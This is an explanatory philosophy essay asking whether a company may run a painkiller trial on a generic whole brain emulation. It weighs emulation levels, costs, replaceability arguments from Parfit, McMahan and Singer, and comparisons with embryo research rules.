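# The Ethics of Experimenting on Generic Whole Brain Emulations

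## What a generic brain emulation is and why anyone would test drugs on one

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of an entire brain and so behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. Most writing on the idea concerns copies of particular people, the "mind uploading" of science fiction. A generic emulation instead has the behaviour and learning capacity typical of the human species, without matching any individual. Neuroscientists would like one to study, and drug developers could give it a medicine and observe the effects. Part of the appeal is moral, because if the model copies nobody, there may seem to be no particular person who could be harmed or whose consent is needed.

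The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can emulate an old games console by reproducing the low-level functions of its hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied it to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an Oxford technical report usually known as the Roadmap. They distinguished an emulation, which mimics a system's internal causal dynamics, from a simulation, which mimics its outward results.

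They also give the distinction in symbols. Say a brain has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and rule F. If the model starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance, it simulates the brain. It emulates the brain only if F and f are the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model would track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

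*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a simulation and an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. By this standard, Stanford's digital brain project looks like a simulation. It will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026).

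This difference matters for drug testing because a simulation fitted to patients' reports on existing painkillers can reproduce the pattern in those reports, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a drug nobody has taken. An emulation would respond to the new drug for the same reasons a brain does.

### The Roadmap's levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom divide success in brain emulation into levels. The lowest three are preparatory: an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b), and a database that combines the two (2). Emulation itself begins at level 3.

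| Level | Name | What the emulation must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human species-typical behaviour and learning capacity |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of that brain's memories and skills |
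| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in some social role, such as a normally human job; at the limit, acquaintances of the original cannot tell the two apart |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the emulated brain would have had; consciousness like that of a normal human being |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original mind, so that the original has a self-interested reason to care what happens to the emulation |

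The generic emulation is level 4, which is defined entirely by what the emulation does and what it can learn. Engineers could, in principle, check this by talking to the emulation, teaching it to juggle, or letting it sleep on a problem. Consciousness becomes part of the definition only at level 6b, and tests like these can't settle whether an emulation is conscious.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that it is "not obvious" how the three criteria at level 6 relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 might entail them, and they set all three aside. They do suggest that if everything mental depends on the physical, a level 3 emulation of fine enough resolution would also reach some or all of the higher levels. They leave open how fine the resolution must be and whether "some" includes consciousness. A laboratory could therefore have a fully tested level 4 emulation and still not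 know whether it had reached level 6b.

Level 6b compares the emulation's experience with what "the particular brain being emulated" would have had, but a generic emulation may have no such brain behind it. The sensible reading therefore uses the looser half of the criterion, which requires consciousness like a normal human being's. A generic emulation cannot meet 6c, because there is no original for it to continue. So making an emulation generic rules out levels 5 and 6c but not 6b.

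### Three ways to make one

Level 4 describes a result and is silent on the method. At least three routes lead there, and they would produce rather different subjects.

The most direct way to make a generic emulation is to scan a donor's brain and leave out the donor's personal memories. Some memories could be lost by accident. Tracing software misses connections between neurons, as proofreaders found with the brain of a fruit fly larva. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if connections hold memories, such gaps could leave an emulated person with something like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Deliberate removal is harder to picture, because nobody knows how to remove the connections that hold a memory of a wedding day without also removing those that hold the word "wedding".

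If amnesia patients are any guide, the emulation would speak the donor's language, know what a hospital is and keep much of the donor's temperament, but it might not know its own name. It is doubtful whether that is generic enough. The emulation falls short of level 5 because it lacks the donor's memories, but Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that someone familiar with an emulated animal could recognise it, and a donor's family might well recognise this emulation.

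A second route pools data from many brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026), who led the 2025 survey, expects the first human emulations to be generic because no single brain will yield enough data, so builders will almost certainly combine measurements from many. A lot can be averaged this way, such as the proportions of different cell types or the chance that one type connects to another. But averaging two people's memories of their mothers would not produce a memory of a typical mother, because the connections that store memories do not correspond from one brain to the next. Language poses the same problem, since each speaker has learned a particular language, and averaging the wiring for English with the wiring for Finnish would probably produce wiring for neither.

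The averaged brain would likely have an adult's anatomy but no past experience. It would fail level 4, which requires the full range of typical behaviour, until someone taught it or copied the missing wiring from a donor. Sandberg and Bostrom are stricter. They write that a model of an organism built from species data, rather than from a particular individual, would not be "a true emulation". But the label matters little morally if the inner workings are right.

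The third route is to grow a brain. Builders would write down the rules by which genes and early activity wire up a nervous system, then run a program that follows them until the brain reaches about the stage of a newborn's. It would have reflexes and could presumably cry. It would have no memories and almost no knowledge, but it could learn. To serve in a trial of medicines for adults, it would first have to live through a childhood, with a simulated body and surroundings. This would take many years of subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, however long the simulation takes to run.

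### What a drug trial needs from the model, and what it would give

A painkiller would have nothing to act on in a brain model that left out chemistry. Morphine, for example, binds to receptors on neurons, which then fire less readily and release less of their own signalling chemicals. A model used to test morphine therefore has to include those receptors and chemicals.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale for this that is separate from the success levels and runs from 1 to 11 in order of increasing detail. At level 4, neurons fire and the connections between them have changing states. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal to each other, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the Roadmap thought a level from 4 to 6 would be enough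 for an emulation. A drug trial seems to need at least level 6. In a coarser model, experimenters could imitate a painkiller by turning down the cells that carry pain signals, but they would be assuming the result they hoped to discover. Even at level 6, they would need to know which receptors a new molecule binds and how tightly, either from laboratory work or from a finer model.

That chemistry would be hard to model. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and call modelling all their interactions "probably crucial" because they affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. The computing power required also rises steeply with each finer level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues include interacting neuromodulator systems, with feedback between them, in their definition of a minimal brain emulation, and report that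 current models still largely omit neuromodulation.

According to the same survey, clinicians see emulation as a way to quickly test neurological and psychiatric treatments while spending less time and money on living subjects. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also lists testing the effectiveness and safety of new drugs among the benefits.

Emulations could overcome some limits of testing drugs on animals and human volunteers. A rat cannot rate its pain from one to ten, and its brain differs from a human's. A human volunteer can rate her pain, but researchers cannot record every neuron in her brain, or return her to the moment before she took the drug to see what would have happened without it. With an emulation, they could record the activity of any cell and start the drug and comparison groups from the same brain in the same state, which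 no clinical trial can do.

Testing drugs on emulations also has scientific limits, which enthusiasts tend to overlook. A brain model does not show what a drug does to the liver unless someone also models the liver. A thousand runs of the same brain would show how much that brain's response varies by chance, but would reveal little about the rare patient whose genes make the drug dangerous.

Researchers want the emulation because it would process pain as a human brain does, down to the chemistry. That similarity also makes the trial morally difficult. A closer match makes the results more informative, but it also makes it harder to be confident that the emulation feels no pain.

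### How far off it is

Schons holds that a working emulation needs at least four things: a wiring diagram, some of the non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model of any animal has all four.

Mapping the brain's wiring has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete maps for the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its roughly 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. In humans, the largest sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells at the time of the 2025 survey. Recording neural activity is harder. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain, and the most anyone has captured is about half of the worm's, for a few minutes. In 2024 a Berkeley group used a model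 built on the fly's wiring to reproduce the circuit activity behind feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a fruit fly "upload" with a virtual body, but engineers had supplied much that the wiring map does not contain (*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026).

The nearest thing to a whole human brain emulation is a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai. It modeled all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors and covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. According to Schons, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI of one author's head, a scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is a feat of computing, but it is nowhere near level 4.

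Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if emulations of small animals succeed first, but says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the wait 20 to 50 years longer. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every part of the work, because so much of it is handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. The Allen Institute's article also puts human emulation a few decades away. On Metaculus, a public prediction site, the 173 forecasters who answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) give a later date, November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207.

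*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has the most explicit estimate of what an emulation would cost to run once it was built. A computer would have to hold the state of all the brain's connections, three to five petabytes of data, in working memory throughout. That would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of the processors that AI companies use. At about $2 an hour each, the emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. The neurons in this estimate have ion channels but no detailed chemistry, so an emulation fit for drug trials would cost more.

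### The example trial

Suppose the technology exists and a company has a new painkiller. The company also has a saved state of a generic emulation, which is a stored file that a computer can start the emulation from. Nothing happens in the file until someone starts it. Each period of operation, from start to pause or deletion, is one run.

The company makes 1,000 runs from the same saved state. In every run, the simulated body sends the brain the signals of a painful injury for 30 minutes of subjective time. The emulation gets the drug in 500 of the runs. The experimenters record what it reports and what its neurons do, then delete it, partly because storing a thousand end states of several petabytes each would be ruinously expensive. On hardware as slow as Fudan's, each run would take 60 hours, though to the emulation it would still be half an hour. The program would have to feed different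 random noise into each run, because otherwise the 500 runs without the drug would be identical and statistically worthless.

A thousand half-hours add up to 500 subjective hours. The emulation goes without relief for 250 of them by design, and for all 500 if the drug doesn't work.

At the essay's prices, the trial would cost $10 million to $40 million at natural speed. The essay puts the practical ceiling at about five times natural speed, which would cut the cost to between $2 million and $8 million. The 41 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* put a subjective hour at $5,306, or about $2.7 million for the trial, but their range of $89.90 to $236,000 an hour gives totals from $45,000 to $118 million. At the essay's rates, a single half-hour run at natural speed costs $10,000 or more, much more than a volunteer would ask, so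 early on the trial would make commercial sense only for experiments that no volunteer could or would undergo. Raising a newborn-like emulation for twenty years would cost at least $3.5 billion at the same rates, so a painkiller company's realistic options are the donor's scan and the averaged brain.

Whether the trial is permissible turns on a handful of terms that ordinary speech runs together.

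Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It doesn't require great intelligence, since a mouse very probably feels pain when its paw is burned. Sentience is narrower than the human-like consciousness of level 6b, but it is the part that matters most in a painkiller trial.

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Someone who smashes a neighbour's laptop wrongs only the neighbour. Most philosophers think sentience is enough for some moral status, but they disagree about how much.

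Philosophers use "person" to mean a being with self-awareness and reason, and most ethical theories give persons the strongest claims of all. The term doesn't depend on species, so a sufficiently intelligent alien would be a person, while a newborn baby, on many accounts, is not yet one. In the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "person emulation" for a copy of a particular mind. A generic emulation could therefore never be a person emulation in their sense, but it might still be a person in the philosophers' sense. Linssen and Koene allow that an emulated individual might have a claim to human rights, but they are writing about copies of particular people.

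Consent is permission from someone who understands the proposal and is free to refuse it. When a patient or research subject cannot give it, the law often lets another person decide on their behalf, which is called proxy consent. In the painkiller trial, it is unclear who could give either kind. Before the first run there is only a file, which cannot consent. Once a run has begun, an emulation made from a donor's scan might understand the question and might refuse.

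The company has its saved state, its drug and its budget. May it run the trial?

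## A drug trial on a generic emulation: the argument that it is no one in particular

One way to defend the trial is to say that it has no victim. If the company burned a human volunteer's arm without asking her, she would be the person it had wronged. With a generic emulation there may seem to be no such person to point to. This defence doesn't depend on doubts about consciousness. It can grant that the emulation is conscious while it runs and that the half-hour hurts. In steps, it goes like this:

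1. Researchers must ask particular persons for consent and protect them from harm. They owe this to nobody else.
2. A generic emulation is not a particular person.
3. So researchers owe a generic emulation neither consent nor protection, and the trial wrongs nobody.

Nobody seems to have defended this argument in print, and the version above is a reconstruction. The closest thing to it comes from a blogger, Baron (2013), who asked in *Artificial brains* what could make it acceptable to switch off a simulated human brain. He thought the likeliest reason was that it would have no relatives to mourn it and no potential beyond what its creators had planned. But he called this reasoning "dubious", because the question is whether the software should have had people around it who cared.

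Scientists who model brains sometimes write as if nothing they did to a model could be wrong. In *Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?*, Comerci, Mosetti and colleagues (2026) write that a computer replica of the brain of a patient who is awake but shows no awareness would "bypass certain ethical issues", since doctors could run any number of tests on it. In *Simulated brain networks reflecting progression of Parkinson's disease*, Jung, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) note that simulated networks are free of the limits on surgery and invasive recording in living patients. But these models are not generic, since each one copies a single patient or volunteer. Their makers feel free to experiment because they assume no mind is present, which would be false of a conscious emulation. Comerci and colleagues stipulate that the replica has none of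 the patient's psychological traits, and Jung and colleagues divide the whole brain into about a hundred regions.

Premise 1 is also too narrow, whatever "generic" means. The duty to obtain consent may apply only to persons, but most people think researchers owe protection from needless pain to anything that can feel it, including a laboratory mouse. The defender can repair the premise by replacing "particular persons" with "particular beings". The argument then depends on what "particular" and "generic" mean. Calling an emulation generic could mean that it is modelled on nobody, that it has no life story, that it is a type rather than an instance, or that another emulation would do just as well.

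### Resembling no one and being no one

In the plainest sense, a generic emulation is one modelled on nobody. There is no donor who could look at it and recognise herself.

In *The unimportance of identity*, Derek Parfit distinguishes qualitative from numerical identity. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Whether an emulation resembles a known person is a question about its qualities, and answering it doesn't settle whether there is someone there to hurt. That is a question about number, and the answer can be "one" even if nobody like that has ever existed. Similarly, a child who happened to grow up with the face in a composite of a thousand portraits would be a particular person, even though the composite is a picture of nobody.

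It would be absurd if being a particular person required being modelled on someone. Ordinary human beings are not modelled on anyone, so an individual emulation would meet this requirement while the person it was modelled on would not.

The fullest description of such a being in the philosophical literature is a thought experiment about AI safety in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, with many of her starting parameters averaged across all of them. The company deceives her, erases her memories, puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see how she reacts, and deletes many of her copies. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which it plausibly wrongs her, including inflicting suffering and destroying what they call "numerous distinct persons".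 None of these wrongs depends on whom Emma resembles, and her mixed origin doesn't make any of them less serious.

Their case rests on the judgment that such treatment would be grossly wrong if done to a human. A defender of the argument from genericness could reply that this assumes what is in dispute, but would then have to explain what being copied from a particular person would add. Linssen and Koene list the capacities that philosophers have proposed as grounds for moral status: consciousness, sentience, a concept of oneself, self-motivated activity, and an understanding of oneself as a continuing subject of experience. An emulation could have all of these without being a copy of anyone.

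A generic emulation can be compared to a hospital patient whom nobody can identify. An ambulance brings in an unconscious man with no wallet or phone, and no relative ever calls. To the hospital he is no one in particular, but if he wakes with a broken leg, he needs morphine as much as any other patient would. Being unknown and alone also makes him easier to wrong, and a surgeon who used him for practice because nobody would complain would be doing something worse than if he had used an identified patient.

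Chomanski (2022) explains why in *Sims and Vulnerability*, using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. A is vulnerable to B if A lacks something it needs to flourish, only B can supply it, and B is free to withhold it. The man in the hospital partly fits this definition, but the emulation in the painkiller trial fits it completely, because it needs relief, only the company can supply it, and the company has decided in advance to withhold it in half the runs. Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, except that an emulation may have an adult's mind and remain this dependent for its whole existence.

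### The type and the run

"Generic emulation" can also name a kind of thing, as "the Model T" names a kind of car that Ford built by the millions. Nobody can hurt the generic emulation in this sense, just as nobody can dent the Model T in general.

This is true, but the company experiments on a particular run, not on the kind. It starts that run at a certain time on certain machines, and the pain occurs in it. The saved state is like the score of a symphony, which makes no sound until someone gives a particular performance of it.

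The confusion arises easily because the company does not want any particular emulation. In 1956 the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean either that the speaker wants a certain sloop or that the speaker wants only to stop being without one, in which case any sloop would do. Someone can want a sloop without wanting a particular one, but anyone who goes sailing sails a particular boat. In the same way, the company can want an emulation without wanting a particular one, but any emulation it burns is a particular emulation. Similarly, the protocol for a human trial may call only for "healthy adults aged 18 to 55", but each person who enrolls is a particular person.

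This would hold even if the runs were identical, although random noise in each would make them differ. A single run is enough to refute the claim that nobody is there, so how much a thousand near-identical runs add up to is a separate problem.

People can wrong someone who doesn't exist yet. A manufacturer that knowingly sells cots with lead paint wrongs the baby who chews on one two years later, even if the baby's parents hadn't met when the cot left the factory. So the company can't show that its decision to start the run wrongs no one just by pointing out that only a file exists when it decides.

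Chomanski describes a case closer to the trial. A genie offers to turn a man's frozen embryo into a child. The child would have a good chance of a decent life, but would carry an implant that let the man alter its moods and personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks the man may accept if everyone in his world reliably does what justice requires, but that accepting would be wrong in a world of cruel and selfish people, because the child would almost certainly be abused. The painkiller company's choice is harder to defend than accepting in the cruel world, because the company's protocol requires the abuse.

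A subtler reply is that the emulation owes its existence to the trial and therefore can't complain of it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if human-like AIs owe their existence to us, we owe them no less for that reason, and probably more. Bradley and Saad add that Emma's company creates her for its own purposes and can foresee harms that will mostly not be for her benefit. The reply also requires that the emulation's life have something good in it, and an emulation that exists for thirty minutes, all of them painful, has little to be grateful for.

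### Without a life story

Having no biography doesn't make the emulation any less able to be hurt. But it is another reason the emulation may seem to be no one, since it has no childhood to remember and no sister to call when the trial is over. This reason is more relevant than the others, because much of what people value in their lives depends on a past and a future.

A newborn has no life story. Well into the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies barely felt pain and wouldn't remember it. Doctors abandoned the practice as evidence accumulated that babies do feel pain, and nobody first had to show that newborns have a life story.

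Profound amnesia is a harder test, because here an adult has lost their life story. In 1985 a viral infection destroyed the memory of Clive Wearing, a British musician. He could remember new events for well under a minute, and he filled diaries with entries saying he was now awake for the first time, often crossing out the earlier ones. An emulation started from a donor's scan, with the personal memories removed, might begin in something like his condition. It would not have been permissible to burn Wearing's hand just because he would soon forget it. He would have felt the pain each second, unable to tell himself how long it had been going on or when it might end.

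Unlike Wearing, the emulation would soon have a past, since anything that reaches level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list can learn. Twenty minutes into the trial, it would remember the first five. It might know that it had asked for help and that none had come, and it might dread the next ten minutes. The trial depends on this memory, since an emulation can't report that the pain is easing unless it remembers how it felt before.

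The saved state may also have a past of its own. Emma's averaged brain doesn't work when the company first switches it on. Her mind needs the equivalent of several million years of biological processing before it resembles a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before she thinks coherently. Those figures are invented, and a real project might need far less processing. But a company that taught a pooled brain to speak before saving it would be wrong to call it a blank.

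Engineers could instead build in a sense of self as if it had come from experience. Baron considers whether that would make it fake. On one theory of meaning, thoughts get their content from the things outside the head that caused them, so a fear of fire in a mind that has never met fire might not be a fear of fire in the usual sense. Baron replies with brains in vats, an old thought experiment in which human brains live on nutrients and receive false sensations. Even someone convinced of the theory would hesitate to cut off the nutrients after the brains had lived this way for years. The theory matters even less for a painkiller trial, because a burning sensation can hurt without being about a real fire.

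### Another would do as well

In the remaining sense of the word, the emulation is generic because it is replaceable, like a screw or a pint of milk. The company certainly sees its runs this way, and if run 412 crashed, a technician would start run 413.

Being replaceable for someone's purposes is very common, and it excuses very little. Any healthy adult could replace any other in most drug trials, and a bus company can usually find another driver, but neither fact permits anyone to hurt the current participant or driver. The company running the drug trial needs the stronger claim that nothing of moral importance is lost when one subject ends and a similar one begins.

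Some philosophers have held similar views, at least for some beings. The defender can use these views to drop the claim that the trial has no victim and argue instead that the victim loses little. On this version, the emulation is somebody, but it has no plans and few memories, and the next run will carry on nearly everything in its mind, so deleting it painlessly may take very little from it. This argument covers only the ending of a run, which is one of several things the trial does.

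#### Parfit on psychological continuity

In *Experiences, subjects, and conceptual schemes*, Parfit rejects the common assumption that what matters in survival is identity, meaning whether the person who wakes up tomorrow will be me. He thinks some of that importance belongs instead to two psychological relations. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or carrying out last week's intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty may be continuous with a girl of eight while remembering almost nothing of her. Both relations come in degrees, unlike identity as people ordinarily think of it.

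Parfit's best-known case for this view concerns a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact Replica on Mars. In the version called the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while the Replica lives on. Parfit (1987) accepts that the Replica is fairly clearly not the traveller, because their lives overlap, and so the traveller is about to die. But he had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival. He compared it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour but unable to remember the second half-hour in the morning. That half-hour is a short branch that leads nowhere, because the woman who wakes continues from an earlier point, yet few people who take such pills think they are facing death.

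A run in the trial is almost exactly such a branch. It starts from the saved state, lasts half an hour and stops. If the company later starts the file again, the new run will continue everything except that half-hour, so on Parfit's view a painless deletion would be close to losing thirty minutes of memory. Baron predicted that researchers who switched off a simulated brain might comfort themselves with having kept its final configuration, ready to be woken. The painkiller company keeps only the starting file, so it couldn't take that comfort about the lost half-hour. And if it never runs the file again after the trial, the last emulation to end will have no continuer.

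Well-known opponents of this view include Bernard Williams, who in 1970 imagined telling someone that he would be tortured tomorrow, and then adding that he would first lose all his memories. News of the memory loss doesn't seem to remove the fear, and if anything seems to add to it. If Williams is right, a chain of memories and intentions can't be all that matters, and a mind with few of them may still have a great deal to lose by ending.

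Other critics argue that someone deciding whether to do anything has to think of herself as the one who will carry it out, so she has practical reason to treat her future as hers, whatever the metaphysics. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, examines these Kantian replies and argues that they fail to separate Parfit's theory from his moral conclusions. Even if the replies succeeded, they would protect only an emulation that deliberates, such as one that resolves to hold on until the pain stops, and not one in the state of a newborn.

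#### McMahan on time-relative interests

Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, drew a measure of the badness of death from ideas like Parfit's. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he argued that the loss to a being depends on two things: how much good its future would have contained, and how strongly it is tied now to itself as it would be then. He called the resulting stake in continuing to live a time-relative interest. If g(t) is the good that a life would contain at a later time t, and r(t) is the strength of those ties on a scale from 0 to 1, the idea can be written roughly as

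loss = sum over all later times of g(t) × r(t).

Suppose two beings would each have had forty good years, each worth one unit. An adult whose ties to those years average 0.8 loses 32 units by dying, while a newborn whose ties average 0.05 loses 2. The numbers are made up, and McMahan doesn't claim that anyone could measure them, but they show how identical futures can be worth very different amounts to those who would have lived them.

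McMahan imagined a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill within five years. A treatment would cure it and allow a long and happy life, but it would also erase every memory and completely change the patient's character and values. Many people would hesitate to take it. If only the amount of future good mattered, they would have no reason to hesitate.

An emulation with no memories, no plans and little sense of itself as existing over time would have weak ties to any future, and so only a small time-relative interest in continuing to exist. The company could add that it would not have kept the emulation running anyway, since another year would cost about $175 million at the lowest early estimate of $20,000 an hour.

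That last move is too convenient, because the company created the emulation and set its budget. It can't eliminate the loss by announcing that it never meant to fund a longer run. If the comparison is with how long the emulation could have run, the loss may be unusually large. Bradley and Saad point out that if a digital mind could live indefinitely, or enjoy more goods than a human can, death would deprive it of more.

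McMahan's account also has consequences that many people reject. It implies that death is a much smaller misfortune for a newborn than for a young adult, and McMahan accepts this. And it seems to imply that an early death would hardly have mattered to someone like Clive Wearing, whose ties to his own future were very weak. But Wearing greeted his wife with joy every time she came into the room, and it is hard to believe that he had almost nothing to lose.

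The account has a limit that matters more for the trial than these objections do. McMahan uses time-relative interests to determine how wrong a killing is only for beings that are not persons. He holds that killing a person is wrong because it violates the respect she is owed, and that it is no less wrong if she has less to lose. An emulation that is self-aware and can reason would count as a person, however short its memory.

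#### Singer on replaceability

Peter Singer's replaceability argument best fits the company's attitude. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer considered farmers who defend eating meat by saying that their animals live well, die painlessly and are replaced by others that live equally well. A utilitarian who adds up all the happiness in the world would see no loss in these deaths. Singer thought this might be right about animals that are not aware of themselves as existing over time. He denied that it holds for persons, because a person wants things for her own future, and satisfying a new person's wants does not make up for leaving hers unsatisfied.

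The argument appeals to anyone who needs to run a thousand trials from one saved state, because replacing one emulation that isn't self-aware with another leaves total welfare unchanged.

But Singer's farm animals have good lives, so replacing one with another keeps total welfare the same. In the painkiller trial, an untreated run consists of thirty minutes of pain, and starting another adds thirty more. Replaceability therefore gives the company a reason to stop after one run, or at least no reason to go on. A utilitarian could still approve of the trial if relief for future patients outweighed all of this suffering. But that justification would apply equally to burning an identifiable human being against their will, so it doesn't depend on the emulation being generic.

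Critics object to replaceability even for happy animals. Tom Regan complained in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that it treats them as receptacles that matter only for the pleasure they contain. Michael Lockwood illustrated the same worry in 1979 with an imaginary firm called Disposapup, which supplies families with puppies, painlessly kills each one when the family goes on holiday, and delivers a new one on their return. If every puppy is happy while it lives and wouldn't have existed otherwise, a believer in replaceability will struggle to say what is wrong with the firm, though most people feel sure that something is. A company that deletes an emulation every half-hour and starts a new one is doing much the same thing.

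### Deletion and the half-hour before it

If all these objections fail, and Parfit, McMahan and Singer are right about ending a life, then a company might permissibly start an emulation without self-awareness, give it a pleasant or neutral experience, and delete it painlessly. The company could perhaps test a sleeping pill or a mild appetite suppressant this way.

None of the three views makes the untreated half-hour in the painkiller trial less bad. They make death less bad by pointing to what is missing afterwards: a continuer who remembers this period, strong ties to later years, or plans left unfinished. Pain is bad while it lasts even without any of these. Parfit imagined a hospital where surgeons must operate without anaesthetic and afterwards make the patient forget. A patient who knows that the operation is still to come will dread it, and the promise of forgetting is little comfort.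 McMahan's discount doesn't make the pain less bad either, because a being in pain has the strongest possible tie to itself at that moment.

The most radical version of "no one in particular" also fails here. Parfit once claimed that reality could be fully described without saying that people exist, which would mean that no pain belongs to anyone in particular. He later called this claim a mistake, but it wouldn't help the company even if it were true. If there are fundamentally no separate persons, pain can't matter only when it belongs to one, so we would have to reject premise 1 rather than dismiss the emulation's pain. Parfit thought that his view of persons, if anything, gave more weight to relieving suffering wherever it occurs.

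The company could redesign the trial to compare the new drug with an established painkiller instead of with nothing, as many human trials do. It could also use milder signals, stop any run in which the pain passed a set level, and let the emulation fall asleep before deletion. Each change would reduce the emulation's suffering, and would be a good idea for a human volunteer or a mouse too.

Whether the company could justify deletion would still depend on which emulation it uses, and the emulations most useful for the trial are the hardest to justify deleting. The three views most easily excuse ending a mind like a newborn's, which can't say where it hurts or how much. Researchers would have to read its pain from its neurons, losing one of the main advantages of an emulation over a rat. An emulation made from a donor's scan could rate its pain from one to ten, compare it with five minutes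 ago and describe the side effects. But a mind that can do all that could also ask the experimenters to stop. It very probably knows that it exists and wants the next few minutes to go differently, and McMahan and Singer would then consider it a person.

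## Embryos, infants and adults who cannot consent

Researchers already experiment on human beings who can't consent. Embryologists grow human embryos in dishes and destroy them within two weeks, and hospitals enrol newborns and people with advanced dementia in trials they cannot understand. A company defending the painkiller trial might call the generic emulation a kind of embryo, which scientists in some countries may make and discard, or a kind of infant, for whom someone else decides.

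An embryo is a fair comparison for an emulation's saved state, but the rules for infants and incapacitated adults fit a running emulation much better, and those rules would forbid the trial.

### The 14-day rule

UK law forbids growing a human embryo in a laboratory for longer than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a band of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail line. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the limit goes back to a 1979 report by a US government advisory board and to the UK's Warnock Report of 1984. Parliament made it law in 1990.

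The Warnock committee gave weight to two biological facts. An embryo of that age can't feel pain, because it has no nervous system yet. It can also still split into twins until about the time the streak appears, so nobody can say before then how many individuals it will become. The committee wanted to give embryos some protection and scientists some room to work, so it needed a limit that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the committee, explaining that "everyone can count up to 14". The committee did not believe that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

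For decades the 14-day rule didn't limit research, because no one could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days, then ended their experiments to comply with the rule, as Scientific American reported. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) are among those who have since proposed doubling the limit, in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

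Laboratories around the world follow guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Until 2021 the guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. They now allow for the possibility under special oversight, according to Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines*. The 2021 position still stands, because an August 2025 update changed only the sections on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025). The guidelines don't override national law. In the UK the limit is still 14 days, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* is part of a review of it.

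If the Warnock committee's reasons are right, scientists may do almost whatever they like with an emulation's saved state. The file can't feel pain, and it never reaches a point where it can become only one individual. An embryo loses the ability to split after about two weeks, but a company can start new runs from a saved file for as long as it keeps the file.

If an emulation with an adult's brain is conscious at all, it is presumably conscious within moments of starting, so a limit based on sentience would be reached almost at once. A 14-day limit would also be useless. Even on hardware as slow as Fudan's, where an emulation would live through only 2.8 hours in 14 days, the company could complete five of its half-hour runs in that time.

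A similar rule would make sense for one kind of emulation, the kind that builders grow from developmental rules. The program would simulate an embryo and then a fetus, and for the first simulated weeks there would be no brain to feel anything. Builders could study this period freely and stop well before the simulated fetus might feel pain. Scientists' estimates of when a real fetus can first feel pain range from about 12 weeks to 28 or later.

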